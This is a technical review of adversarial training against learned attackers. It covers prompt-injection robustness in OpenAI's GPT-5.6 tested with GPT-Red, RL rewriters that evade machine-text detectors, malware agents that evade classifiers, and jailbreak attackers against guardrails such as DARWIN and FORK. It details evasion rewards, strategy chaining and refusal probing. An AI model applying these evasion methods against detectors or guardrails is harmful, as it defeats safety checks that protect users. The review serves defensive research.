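| Unseen datasets | One dataset from each domain, such as web search | Robustness above 50%, at most 89% |
| Unseen domain | Agentic coding, which OpenAI left out entirely | Robustness above 50%, at most 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red | Fresh attacks on the competition scenarios, with the query tool | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
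| Human attacks | Attacks that people wrote for the competition | Robustness of 100%, after correcting one grading error |

For the first row, OpenAI split the data in an unusual way. It ran each attack several times against a defender and recorded how often the attack worked. It then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. For example, if four attacks worked 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the time, the first two would be used for training and the last two for testing.

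A random split would be easier to pass, because if the attacker repeated itself, near-copies of the same attack would appear on both sides. With a split by strength, the model must resist attacks that are more effective than any it saw from that collection. Both halves still come from GPT-Red, so they may share techniques, and the strength of an attack depends on the defender OpenAI used to measure it. The unseen coding domain instead tests whether resistance carries over to new kinds of task.

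Robustness of 50% to 89% is much less impressive than a failure rate of 0.05%, but it is probably a better measure of how the model handles attacks unlike those in its training. Some of the shortfall comes from wrong labels, ambiguous cases and errors in the reward, which OpenAI notes can keep any model from scoring 100%. The perfect score on human attacks, by contrast, can overstate the model's robustness, because people wrote those attacks for older models and couldn't revise them after seeing GPT-5.6 resist.

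GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on all six of OpenAI's test sets for direct prompt injection. Five contain attacks from OpenAI's own trained or prompted attackers, including one set from a run against ten defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that machine-written sets are closer to what GPT-5.6 saw in training. The sixth, Tensor Trust, comes from an online game in which people tried to get past password protection.

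### What outsiders cannot check

According to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI considers GPT-Red too effective to release. This is reasonable, because anyone who had it could attack other companies' agents. But without it, outside researchers can't rerun its attacks on GPT-5.6, measure how varied they are, or check whether any of the successful ones were invalid. OpenAI ran the competition scenarios on its own copy of the environment, and most of its other test sets are internal.

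It is also hard to tell how much of GPT-5.6's robustness comes from GPT-Red. OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with earlier models, which differ in many other ways, and several of them had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. Comparing GPT-5.6 with a version trained the same way but without GPT-Red's attacks would isolate their effect. Another version, trained on attacks from a GPT-Red that had trained against only one defender, would show what the pool contributed.

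OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and didn't become robust by refusing legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no figures to support this. Outsiders can test these claims by giving the model harmless tasks. They can also train their own attackers against it, although an attacker trained with far less computing power than GPT-Red could easily miss weaknesses that a stronger one would find.

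## Detectors of machine-written text and malware

In two lines of research older than GPT-Red, the defender is a detector, and the attacker starts from an input that the detector should flag. In one, a rewriter rewords machine-written text until a detector classifies it as human-written. In the other, a malware agent edits a malicious program until a classifier labels it harmless. Either attacker can win without doing its task, the rewriter by destroying the text's meaning and the malware agent by breaking the program, just as an attacker can leave out the personal data it was supposed to disguise.

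### RADAR (2023)

In *RADAR*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) trained a paraphraser and a text detector against each other, which they believe no one had done before. They started with 160,000 human-written web documents and had a language model continue the first 30 tokens of each to produce a machine-written counterpart. The paraphraser rewords this machine text, and the detector estimates the probability $D(x)$ that a human wrote a given text $x$.

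The paraphraser's reward for a rewrite $x_p$ is simply $D(x_p)$. Training uses PPO and minimises the loss

$$L_{\text{paraphraser}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon),\, r\}\cdot A\big] - \gamma S$$

Here $A$ is the normalised reward, and $r$ is how many times more likely the updated paraphraser is to write the text than the version that wrote it. The cap at $1+\epsilon$ removes the incentive to change too much in one step. The last term rewards unpredictable wording, $S$, with a weight of 0.01.

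The detector then trains on the human text $x_h$, the machine text $x_m$ and the paraphrase $x_p$:

$$L_{\text{detector}} = -\mathbb{E}\log D(x_h) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log(1-D(x_m)) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log(1-D(x_p))$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, a paraphrase that the detector rates 90% likely to be human adds about 1.15 to the detector's loss, compared with about 0.05 for one rated 10% likely. There are two machine-written texts for every human one, so weighting each machine-written text by 0.5 gives both classes equal weight. The attacker and detector take turns training until the detector stops improving on separate validation texts.

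Hu and colleagues repeated this for eight language models and tested the detectors on news, encyclopedia passages, stories, and essays by non-native English speakers. The table gives the average AUROC. The last three detectors compute statistics from a language model's token probabilities instead of learning from examples.

| Detector | Machine text, unaltered | Reworded by RADAR's paraphraser | Reworded by GPT-3.5-Turbo |
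|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| DetectGPT | 0.867 | 0.159 | 0.434 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |

RADAR was not trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases, so its resistance does transfer to another paraphraser. But GPT-3.5-Turbo was only instructed to make the text sound more human and got no feedback from the detector. The test therefore gives little evidence of how RADAR would perform against a rewriter that trains against the finished detector.

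RADAR also did better on its own paraphraser's output than on unaltered machine text. This suggests that it had partly learned to recognise the paraphraser.

The paraphraser's reward doesn't depend on preserving meaning. Hu and colleagues checked quality afterwards by having GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the trained paraphrasers with the untrained one, and the trained ones scored higher. This suggests that training didn't make the writing worse, but it doesn't establish that the paraphrases kept the original content.

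### RADAR at a fixed false positive rate

AUROC covers every threshold, including many that would flag far too many human texts as machine-written. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) compares nine detectors at thresholds that flag 1% of unaltered human texts. RADAR had the highest AUROC on unaltered text, 0.874, but caught only 24% of machine texts. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, had an AUROC of 0.854 and caught 74%. Paraphrasing lowered RADAR's detection rate only to 21%, but RADAR caught few machine texts to begin with.

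RADAR also did poorly on text from newer models. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had recent models rewrite US government texts in a typical machine style, then ran the drafts through a "humanizer", a tool that rewords machine text to look human. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the human originals, RADAR caught 4.3% of the drafts and 5.2% of the humanized versions, about what random guessing would achieve. This is a severe test, because machine rewrites of human texts are harder to detect than text a model writes from scratch.

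Setting a threshold on unaltered human text can also hide false alarms on text that people wrote themselves and then ran through a grammar checker or translator. Shill and Nandi therefore alter the human and machine texts in the same way. When they translated only the machine texts into another language and back, RADAR's AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956. When they translated the human texts too, the AUROC fell to 0.554, and RADAR flagged 37% of the human texts as machine-written. RADAR seems to have been detecting whether a text had been translated more than who originally wrote it.

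### Rewriters trained against text detectors

In *AuthorMist*, David and Gervais (2025) used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter model to reword machine text. The reward was one minus the detector's estimated probability that a machine wrote the text. There was no reward for keeping the meaning, only a KL penalty. They trained six versions, each against one detector. Some of the detectors were commercial services that the training program queried over the internet. Between 78.6% and 96.2% of rewrites passed as human, depending on the detector.

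In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a rewriter against two detectors, RoBERTa and Fast-DetectGPT, and added a small reward for similar embeddings. They kept two more detectors, Binoculars and MAGE, for testing. The table shows the percentage of nearly 15,000 machine texts that each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate. The last two rows measure similarity in meaning on a scale from 0 to 1. The entailment measure has a language model estimate how likely each text is to follow from the other, and uses the lower estimate as the score.

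| | Original | Plain paraphrase | AuthorMist | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 20.3 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 38.8 | 14.8 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| Binoculars | 36.7 | 15.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| MAGE | 84.3 | 72.0 | 65.1 | 8.9 |
| Average detection | 45.0 | 28.4 | 20.3 | 2.4 |
| Embedding similarity | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.958 | 0.901 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.829 | 0.316 |

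AuthorMist's average success rate here is 79.7%, within the range its developers reported. But at this strict threshold, 55% of the original texts and 71.6% of plain paraphrases also got past the detectors, so a rewriter's success rate means little without these baselines.

StealthRL beat all four detectors, including the two it hadn't trained against, but its rewrites preserved meaning poorly. Their embedding similarity was fairly high, at 0.901, but the entailment score suggests that many of them added, dropped or changed something. GPT-5 nano, used as a judge, gave StealthRL's rewrites 2.6 out of 5 for similarity, compared with 4.1 for plain paraphrases. Ranganath and Ramesh therefore present StealthRL as a stress test rather than a good paraphraser.

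StealthRL's rewrites nearly always scored as more human than real human writing on Binoculars, whose AUROC on them was 0.055. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.945, so a second threshold for text that looks too human might catch many of these rewrites, at least until somebody trained a rewriter to evade that threshold too.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to control the loss of meaning directly. Their method, DEPO, maximises evasion on the condition that an average similarity score stays at or above 0.85. The score, BERTScore, matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context. Each rewrite's advantage is

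$$A = A_{\text{evasion}} + \lambda A_{\text{similarity}}$$

and after every update the program adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda - \eta\,(\text{average similarity} - 0.85)\big)$$

$\lambda$ grows when average similarity drops below 0.85, which makes similarity matter more, and shrinks when the average is above 0.85, which lets the rewriter concentrate on evasion. Developers can therefore choose the similarity they want without guessing which weight will produce it. With a fixed weight of 0.5 on similarity, the average was only 0.837, and fewer rewrites evaded detection than with DEPO.

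At a 1% false positive rate, DEPO cut the MAGE detector's detection rate from 92.2% to 4.3%, with an average similarity of 0.857. RADAR was trained against its own paraphraser, but this gave it little protection from a new one trained to beat it. A separate version of DEPO trained against RADAR cut RADAR's detection rate from 36.9% to 3.6%, with a similarity of 0.850. Plain paraphrasing lowered it to 16.5%.

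In the MAGE test, DEPO's rewrites are as similar to the source as plain paraphrases are (0.854), which is better evidence of preserved meaning than there is for StealthRL. This average is unlikely to hide a mix of untouched and mangled texts. Rewrites that stayed almost identical to the source evaded MAGE only 8% of the time, so DEPO could not have reached 95.7% evasion by leaving many texts alone. BERTScore values from different papers aren't comparable. StealthRL, for example, scores 0.868 in its own paper and 0.613 in DEPO's.

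Each version of the attack worked best against the detector that supplied its reward. On the same collection of texts, and at each detector's ordinary threshold, the version trained against MAGE fooled MAGE 86% of the time and RADAR 65%. The version trained against RADAR fooled RADAR 95% of the time and MAGE 19%.

Developers can also tune the language model that writes the text, which leaves no original to preserve. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) did this with pairs of preferred and rejected texts and reported that detectors lost between 5 and 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the type of text.

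### Retraining text detectors

Detectors can learn to catch a particular rewriter. *MASH* (2026) describes a rewriter that imitates human style. Retraining a detector on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 of its rewrites cut the rewriter's success rate to nearly zero in most subject areas, but made the detector less accurate on unaltered text. The test did not let the rewriter adapt to the retrained detector. *DAMAGE* (2025) includes a harder test, in which a detector trained on humanized text kept some of its robustness against a humanizer optimised to beat it.

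Several newer systems update the attacker and detector together, as RADAR did. In *Kill two birds with one stone* (2025), a reinforcement-learning agent adjusts how strongly it perturbs the training texts while the detector learns from them. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) uses an attacker that changes selected words instead, and reports good results against 16 kinds of attack.

Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, train a detector from as few as 32 examples. Their attacker is a language model that sees one very human-like text and one very machine-like text before each rewrite. The attack doesn't use reinforcement learning, but it learns from the detector's verdicts which texts to show the model. Four kinds of attack succeeded against this detector 10% of the time on average, about 3.7 percentage points less than against the best earlier detector. RADAR, trained on 64 examples,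 fell close to chance against one strong rewriting attack.

### Anderson's malware agent (2018)

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to malware before they applied it to text detection. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier that detects Windows malware by examining program files without running them. The classifier was trained on 100,000 files, and at its chosen threshold it detected about 90% of malware with a false positive rate of about 1%.

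The agent starts with a malicious file that the classifier detects and can make up to ten edits, such as adding unused material or compressing the file. These edits should not change the program's behaviour. After each edit, the agent receives a reward of 10 if the classifier labels the file harmless and 0 otherwise. The agent also receives a numerical summary of the file, but it has no information about the classifier beyond this label.

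The trained agent found weaknesses in the classifier only slightly more often than random edits did. On up to 200 new files from a mixed collection of malware, it succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 23% for random edits. The rates were 12% and 9% for ransomware, 10% and 9% for a virus family called Virut, and 19% and 18% for a type of adware. With so few files, chance could explain all of these differences.

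Anderson and colleagues then added 1,543 evasive ransomware files to the training data and retrained the classifier. The agent's success rate on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. This is weak evidence that retraining made the classifier harder to beat, because the difference is only about eight files and the agent did not train again on the new classifier.

The researchers also ran ten of the evasive files in a virtual machine, and only eight worked properly. With so small a sample, the true share of working files could be anywhere from under half to nearly all. The edits were safe for a normal file, but malware often breaks the rules of the file format on purpose, which can make the editing software misread it.

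The other fault is that the editing software left unusual traces in every file it changed, so a classifier retrained on those files could learn to detect the software instead of the malware. RADAR's trouble with translated human text looks like the same mistake. Adding harmless programs edited with the same software to the training data would make the traces less useful for identifying malware, and testing on such programs would show whether the classifier relies on the traces.

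### Later malware agents

Later papers report much higher evasion rates. *MERLIN* (2022) reports 100% against MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and 67% against EMBER, a decision-tree model. A different learning algorithm raised the EMBER rate to 74.2% and the rate against a commercial antivirus product from 30% to 70%.

Such rates depend heavily on the set-up. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) cites a comparison in which Anderson's published software evaded MalConv 32.5% of the time and EMBER 15%. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cites another agent that evaded a decision-tree model 68.64% of the time and MalConv 13.32%, whereas MERLIN evaded MalConv more often. Evasion rates are therefore useful mainly for comparing attackers within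 one study.

The strongest recent result comes from *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026), which trained an agent to learn how to modify an Android app and when to query a detector that returns only a verdict. The agent evaded seven detectors 78.8% of the time on average, a relative improvement of 20.9% to 39.2% over earlier methods. Retraining detectors on its attacks also gave them more general robustness than retraining on attacks from those methods. This is consistent with AdvGRPO, where a more capable attacker produced a better defender.

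A 2025 agent called ADVeRL-ELF applies the approach to Linux programs. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) uses a reinforcement-learning agent as the adaptive attacker in repeated rounds of attack and retraining. Every edit must leave the file able to run and carry out its original malicious function.

### Is the altered input still a true positive?

Whether a broken output counts as a successful evasion depends on what the label describes. "Malware" describes what a program does, so a broken file that gets past a classifier is not a missed attack, and counting it inflates the evasion rate. "Machine-written" describes where a text came from, so a machine's rewrite is still machine-written even if it is nonsense. Checking the rewrite's meaning shows whether the evasion would be useful to someone who wanted to pass the text off as their own.

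The boundary of the text label is also unclear, because people have machines edit what they wrote. Hu and colleagues labelled paraphrased human text as machine-written, whereas Shill and Nandi counted altered human text as human. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of matched texts, includes both directly generated texts and human texts that a model had rewritten. Wang, Zhu and Chen report that, at a 1% false positive rate, two detectors caught 91% to 94% of the generated texts but only 15% to 31% of the rewritten ones.

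Experimenters can test directly whether altered malware still behaves like the original by running it. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier attack on PDF malware detectors in which every altered file ran in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and a program compared its behaviour with the original's. Such tests take a lot of computing, so many experimenters rely instead on edits that should leave the behaviour unchanged. No equivalent test exists for text, so experimenters use approximate measures of meaning.

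| Check | Where it appears | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | AuthorMist, StealthRL | Changed details in a text on the same subject |
| BERTScore | DEPO, StealthRL | A wrong name or number in an otherwise close rewrite |
| Two-way entailment | StealthRL's evaluation | Whatever the entailment model misjudges |
| Matching names, numbers and quotations | The study of humanizers | Changes of meaning that leave these intact |
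| Edits that should be safe | Anderson's agent | Files that the editing software misreads |
| Running the file in a sandbox | The PDF attack | Behaviour that didn't occur during the run |

Wang, Zhu and Chen's study of humanizers found many errors that the looser measures can overlook. They wrote a program that extracts the numbers, names and quotations from a text and looks for each one in the rewrite. Each of the 11 commercial humanizers they tested changed or dropped at least one item in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most changes were to phrases in quotation marks, many of which weren't anyone's actual words. For names and numbers alone, the range was 11% to 58%. Each percentage is based on at most 20 documents. These tools may not use reinforcement learning, but a rewriter trained with a similarity reward could make the same errors without losing much reward.

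Most studies report evasion and preservation as separate averages, which don't show how many altered inputs achieve both. If half of all rewrites evade the detector and half keep their meaning, the share that does both could be anything from zero to half. Experimenters can measure this share by testing each altered input and counting only those that evade the detector and keep their original meaning or function. For example, if eight in ten of Anderson's evasive files still worked, the agent's 24% success rate on mixed malware would fall to about 19%.

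## Guardrail classifiers trained and tested against learned attackers

A file is malware because of what the program does, but whether a request to a chatbot or an agent breaks the rules depends on the written policy of the company running it. For example, one policy in *AgentPolicyForge* caps transfers at $500. A $600 transfer uses a permitted tool and looks like any other transfer, so a guardrail can catch it only by applying the policy.

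Even with a written policy, the language model and the rule-checking program that labelled the training cases in *AgentPolicyForge* disagreed on 191 of the 3,036 cases the program could decide. In 180 of those disagreements, the program found a violation and the language model didn't. As with the bank's personal-data detector, an attacker can earn reward from labelling mistakes without finding a weakness in the guardrail.

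Guardrails also usually act without human review. An analyst in a security centre can dismiss a false alarm, but a guardrail's false alarm blocks a legitimate user's request. Each refusal shows an attacker that the last attempt failed, and one that gives reasons may also reveal what to change.

Five recent systems train a guardrail against an attacker that learns. In all five, the defender is a detector that checks requests, replies or an agent's actions, and the model it protects stays unchanged. Only DuoGuard's attacker learns by updating its weights.

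### DuoGuard's generator and classifier

DuoGuard comes from Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*. The attacker is a generator with eight billion parameters and no safety training to speak of, and the detector is a classifier with half a billion. Training covers English, French, German and Spanish, and starts from about two million public texts labelled safe or harmful. Each round has four steps:

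1. The generator writes eight versions of a labelled text in a chosen language, and tries to keep the label true.
2. An untrained copy of the generator rates how harmful each version is, from 1 to 5. The program discards versions whose rating doesn't fit the label, refusals, and versions whose length differs from the original's by more than 200 characters.
3. The classifier labels the remaining versions. The ones it gets wrong join the training data, and the classifier trains again from scratch.
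4. The generator trains on pairs of its own texts, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other one. The preferred text is one that fooled the classifier and kept its label. The other is one that the classifier got right, or one that fooled it only by losing its label.

Deng and colleagues classify DPO as offline reinforcement learning because the generator learns from stored texts instead of receiving rewards as it writes. Half of the generator's task is to rewrite safe texts, so it searches for false alarms as well as missed attacks, unlike an attacker that produces only attacks.

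The check in step 2 is a weak point because the same base model writes and rates the texts. It may miss cases where its own rewrite has turned a harmful request into a harmless one, and the classifier would then train on wrong labels.

### DuoGuard's convergence proof

Deng and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this training converges. Let $C(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$ of a generated text $x$. The game is

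$$\min_{C}\,\max_{G}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[-\log C(y\mid x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}})$$

The generator $G$ is trained to make the classifier give the correct label a low probability, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the original generator $G_{\text{ref}}$. An equilibrium exists because the objective is concave in the generator's probabilities and convex in the classifier's.

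It is harder to show that alternating best responses converge to the equilibrium, since they cycled in the game with two detectors and two attacks. The KL penalty prevents cycling by making the generator respond gradually. The generator's best response multiplies the original probability of each text by $C(y\mid x)^{-1/\beta}$, so when $\beta$ is large, a change in the classifier changes the generator only slightly. If $\beta$ is large enough, each round shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by at least a fixed factor.

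The proof assumes a finite number of possible texts, and that both sides find their exact best response each time. It also assumes that the classifier always gives each label a probability of at least $\gamma$, and that the generator produces every possible text with a probability of at least $\alpha$. The two sides then converge if

$$\frac{4}{\alpha\,\beta\,\delta\,\gamma^{\,1+1/\beta}} < 1$$

where $\delta$ is a lower bound on a normalising term and is close to 1 when $\beta$ is large.

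This condition requires a very strong penalty. With $N$ possible texts, $\alpha$ can't exceed $1/N$, and with two labels $\gamma$ can't exceed one half, so $\beta$ has to be more than $8N$. Even if only 1,000 texts were possible, $\beta$ would have to exceed 8,000. At that $\beta$, the generator's best response would barely differ from the original generator. The probability of a text that the classifier gets wrong with 99% confidence, relative to one that it gets right with 99% confidence, would rise by less than 0.1%. The proof therefore covers a generator that hardly learns to attack. Training may well converge with a weaker penalty, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

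The actual training also differs from the idealised game. The classifier trains on the original data plus all its past mistakes, rather than on everything the current generator writes, and the reported progress covers only two rounds.

### Results against larger guardrails

The finished classifier did well compared with guardrails many times its size. The table shows F1 scores in English. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so missed attacks and false alarms both lower it.

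| Benchmark | DuoGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 |

DuoGuard also had the highest average in the other three languages, with 71.9 against 61.3 in German. It took about 16 milliseconds per input, compared with 59 for Llama Guard 3.

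One benchmark, RTP-LX, accounts for more than 60% of the lead in English. The original training data also included the training portions of ToxicChat and BeaverTails, which probably helped on those two benchmarks. The larger model did better on XSTest, which tests whether a guardrail can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

I would not credit much of this to adversarial pressure.

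The original texts were 81% English, whereas only 13% of the first round's new texts were, and the largest gains came in Spanish and German. The generator seems to have helped mainly by supplying missing languages. All six benchmarks are fixed collections, so the results don't show how the finished classifier would perform against an attacker trained to beat it.

### Attackers that grow a list of strategies

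An attacker can also learn without changing its weights, by keeping a list of what works. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with 50 disguise strategies and expands the list to 200. New strategies come from public sources, from combining and mutating existing ones, and from analysing failures. It adds a strategy only if it differs from the others and succeeds often enough against a test model.

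If one strategy fails, the attacker applies another on top of it, up to three in a row. A table $T$ records how promising each strategy $j$ is as a follow-up to strategy $i$. After each attempt, the program updates the entry with a rule borrowed from a reinforcement learning method called Q-learning:

$$T(i,j) \leftarrow T(i,j) + a\big[r + g\max_k T(j,k) - T(i,j)\big]$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $a$ sets the speed of learning, and $g$ sets the weight given to later steps. With 200 strategies, every entry starts at 0.005. If $a$ is 0.1 and $g$ is 0.9, one success raises the entry to about 0.105. After the program rescales the row so it adds up to one, the attacker picks that follow-up 9.5% of the time instead of 0.5%.

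With up to 60 queries per request, this attacker got 99.7% of HarmBench requests past the guardrail Qwen3Guard and 99.2% past another, YuFeng-XGuard. It needed an average of only 2.7 queries against Qwen3Guard and 3.7 against YuFeng-XGuard. A language model checked that each disguised prompt kept the meaning of the original request. The test didn't include a chatbot behind the guardrail, and one might still have refused some of these prompts.

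Qi and colleagues then trained their own guardrail, starting from Qwen3Guard, on prompts that the attacker disguised to fool the current version. Its average detection rate on nine benchmarks was 95.0%, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. Four control versions with matched training budgets help to explain the gain:

| Training attacks | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed set written in advance by the 200-strategy attacker | 89.6% |
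| New attacks on the current guardrail, fixed list of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks on the current guardrail, fixed list of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing list, but no feedback from the current guardrail to the list or table | 91.7% |
| Full method | 95.0% |

Attacking the current guardrail instead of reusing old attacks added 2.9 points, and letting the attacker's list of strategies grow during training added another 2.5. The guardrail also improved against families of attack it had never trained on. Their success rate fell from 54% early in training to 26% at the end, compared with 49% for a version whose attacker kept its original 50 strategies.

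### The fixed-archive control

*AgentPolicyForge* includes a similar control, with a less favourable result for the growing archive of strategies. The attacker, a frozen Claude Sonnet 4.6, looks up strategies in the archive. The guard, based on Qwen3-14B, trains for ten rounds on tool calls with known labels. The archive grew from 18 strategies to 25 in one run and stayed at 18 in the other.

The guard can let a call pass, block it, or ask for verification, among other responses. In the main test, only a block stops the call. The table also shows the results when a request for verification or any stricter response counts as a block. Attack success is the share of 535 attack scenarios in which a forbidden call goes through. The false alarm columns give the share of 535 harmless scenarios with at least one blocked call. All figures are percentages.

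| Guard | Attack success, blocks only | False alarms, blocks only | Attack success, all flags block | False alarms, all flags block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 14.6 |
| Trained, fixed archive | 10.8 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| Trained, growing archive | 8.2 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 12.5 |

Under the main rule, the growing archive cut attack success by 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.1). Under the stricter rule, this advantage disappeared, and the guard with the fixed archive missed one fewer attack. Of the 15 attacks that only the growing-archive guard blocked, the fixed-archive guard flagged 13 for verification. The new strategies therefore mostly led the guard to block violations it could already detect, instead of only flagging them.

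The same is partly true of the training as a whole. The untrained guard also flagged nearly all the violations, but it often requested verification instead of blocking. Training did make the guard somewhat more accurate, since both kinds of error fell under the stricter rule. On 67 scenarios from unfamiliar groups, the growing archive's advantage under the main rule was 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

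The experiment tested every guard on the same stored tool calls, so it doesn't show how well either guard would work against an attacker that adapted to it. Each version of the training also ran only once. Qi and colleagues' results are better evidence for a growing list because they include unfamiliar families of attack, but nobody has checked whether their gain would also shrink at a different threshold.

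### Forgetting and diminishing returns

*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does not change either side's weights. The attacker refines its prompts over up to 30 attempts per request. The guardrail is a language model that follows written rules, and after each round another model adds rules based on the successful attacks. Four rounds cost about $11 at public prices.

The guardrail stopped none of the attacks at first and 45% by the last round. The average number of attempts before an attack succeeded rose from 1.5 to 11.1.

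To measure forgetting, Huang and colleagues saved the successful attacks from each round and ran them against later guardrails. The score for the guardrail after round $i$ is the share of $A_j$, the set of saved attacks from round $j$, that it stops. The scores for old attacks rose as the guardrail gained rules, unlike those of the retrained power-grid detectors. One likely reason is that adding a rule leaves the earlier rules in place, while retraining changes the weights that store what the detector learned earlier. This test is easier to pass than full cross-play, where saved attackers can adjust their attacks to the new guardrail.

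The false positive rate stayed close to zero in all rounds. But Huang and colleagues measured it on harmless prompts that a language model had written to check the new rules, three for each harmful prompt. The system also used these prompts to keep its rules from becoming too broad, so the rate could be higher on other harmless prompts.

The guardrail also did well on fixed collections of jailbreaks. After the rounds, it stopped 99% of prompts from JailbreakBench. The starting guardrail had stopped 96% of those prompts but none of the attacks tailored to it. Other published detectors have failed in the same way once someone designed an attack for them.

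Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran the full cross-play in *FORK*. Their guardrail approves or rejects an agent's tool calls and replies. The attacker and guardrail both learn by editing libraries of written skills, while all model weights stay fixed. *FORK* keeps every version of both and picks training opponents by solving a small game over those versions, much as double oracle does.

The guardrail improved mainly in the early rounds. Averaged over all saved attackers, attack success fell from 51.0% against the first guardrail to 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two. It then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Each new attacker still did slightly better than the previous one against the current guardrail, with success rates rising from 35.9% to 37.5%, from 31.2% to 35.9%, and from 37.5% to 39.1%.

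These figures come from the 65 pairs of tasks used in training, so they show how training went, not how well the guardrail works elsewhere. Each pair accounts for about 1.5 points, so each of the attackers' gains amounts to only one to three pairs. No attacker was best against every guardrail. A second-round attacker did best against the third-round guardrail, ahead of two newer attackers, so keeping old opponents in the pool was worthwhile. Man and colleagues chose the second-round guardrail for use because later ones were no better.

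### What a refusal gives away

In their held-out tests, Man and colleagues use 677 scenarios from published benchmarks and an attacker that reads every refusal. In 474 of the scenarios, a legitimate user makes a request and the attacker tampers with the messages and tool results the agent sees. The guardrail gets a protected copy of the user's original request, which many real systems may not be able to provide.

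Suppose the user asks the agent to raise a rent payment after reading a letter from the landlord, and an attacker has added a new account number to the letter. If the guardrail blocks the payment without giving a reason, the agent may abandon the rent increase instead of correcting the account number. If the guardrail explains that a new account must appear in two records, the attacker can forge a second record. A safer explanation is that the user asked to change the payment amount, not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the explanation doesn't give the attacker a condition to satisfy.

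The table shows results with the same agent and guardrail models as in training. An attack counts as successful if any of five attempts works. All figures are percentages.

| Guardrail | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 73.8 | 81.8 |
| Untrained, fixed refusal | 30.3 | 58.6 | 70.9 |
| Untrained, explains refusals | 39.3 | 60.1 | 71.5 |
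| Trained | 31.1 | 68.4 | 77.9 |
| Trained while the attacker could not read refusals | 39.5 | 61.9 | 78.5 |

When an untrained guardrail explained its refusals, attack success rose by nine points and the user hardly benefited. Training removed most of that increase, but the trained guardrail was no safer than an untrained one that gave a fixed refusal. Training did make the agent more useful, raising its task completion under attack by about ten points. The last row suggests that the guardrail learns which refusals are dangerous only if the attacker reads them during training.

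The main results use a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to run the guardrail with the same written skills. Averaged over three agents, attack success fell from 78.4% to 14.1%, while the best competing guardrail left it at 55.0%. The agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by only half a percentage point. In the other 203 scenarios, the attacker is the user, so there is no legitimate request for comparison. Attack success fell less there, from about 62% to 28%. The test attacker adapts within each attempt but was not trained against the finished guardrail, and Man and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker trained this way might find other failures.

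### What the different attackers found

DuoGuard's generator found texts in under-represented languages that the classifier mislabelled, including harmless ones. The generator's limit on length changes kept it from wrapping a short request in a long story, so it could not find many of the disguises that other attackers use.

DARWIN's attacker found combinations of disguises, many of them based on techniques that were already public. Removing its outside sources cut its success rate against Qwen3Guard from 99.7% to 87.5%, more than removing any other part did. Without the table for choosing follow-ups, the attacker still succeeded 95.0% of the time but needed 15 queries instead of 2.7.

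*AgentPolicyForge* added seven new strategies to its archive in ten rounds. When the developers tested them on training scenarios, four produced six new successes in total, and the other three were only required not to make results worse.

FORK's attacker found weaknesses that appear only after a refusal. It could retry a rejected action in another form, such as by splitting it into parts or using a different tool. It could also ask about one item after another until the refusals revealed a confidential list. An attacker that sends a single message and never sees the reply can't discover either weakness.

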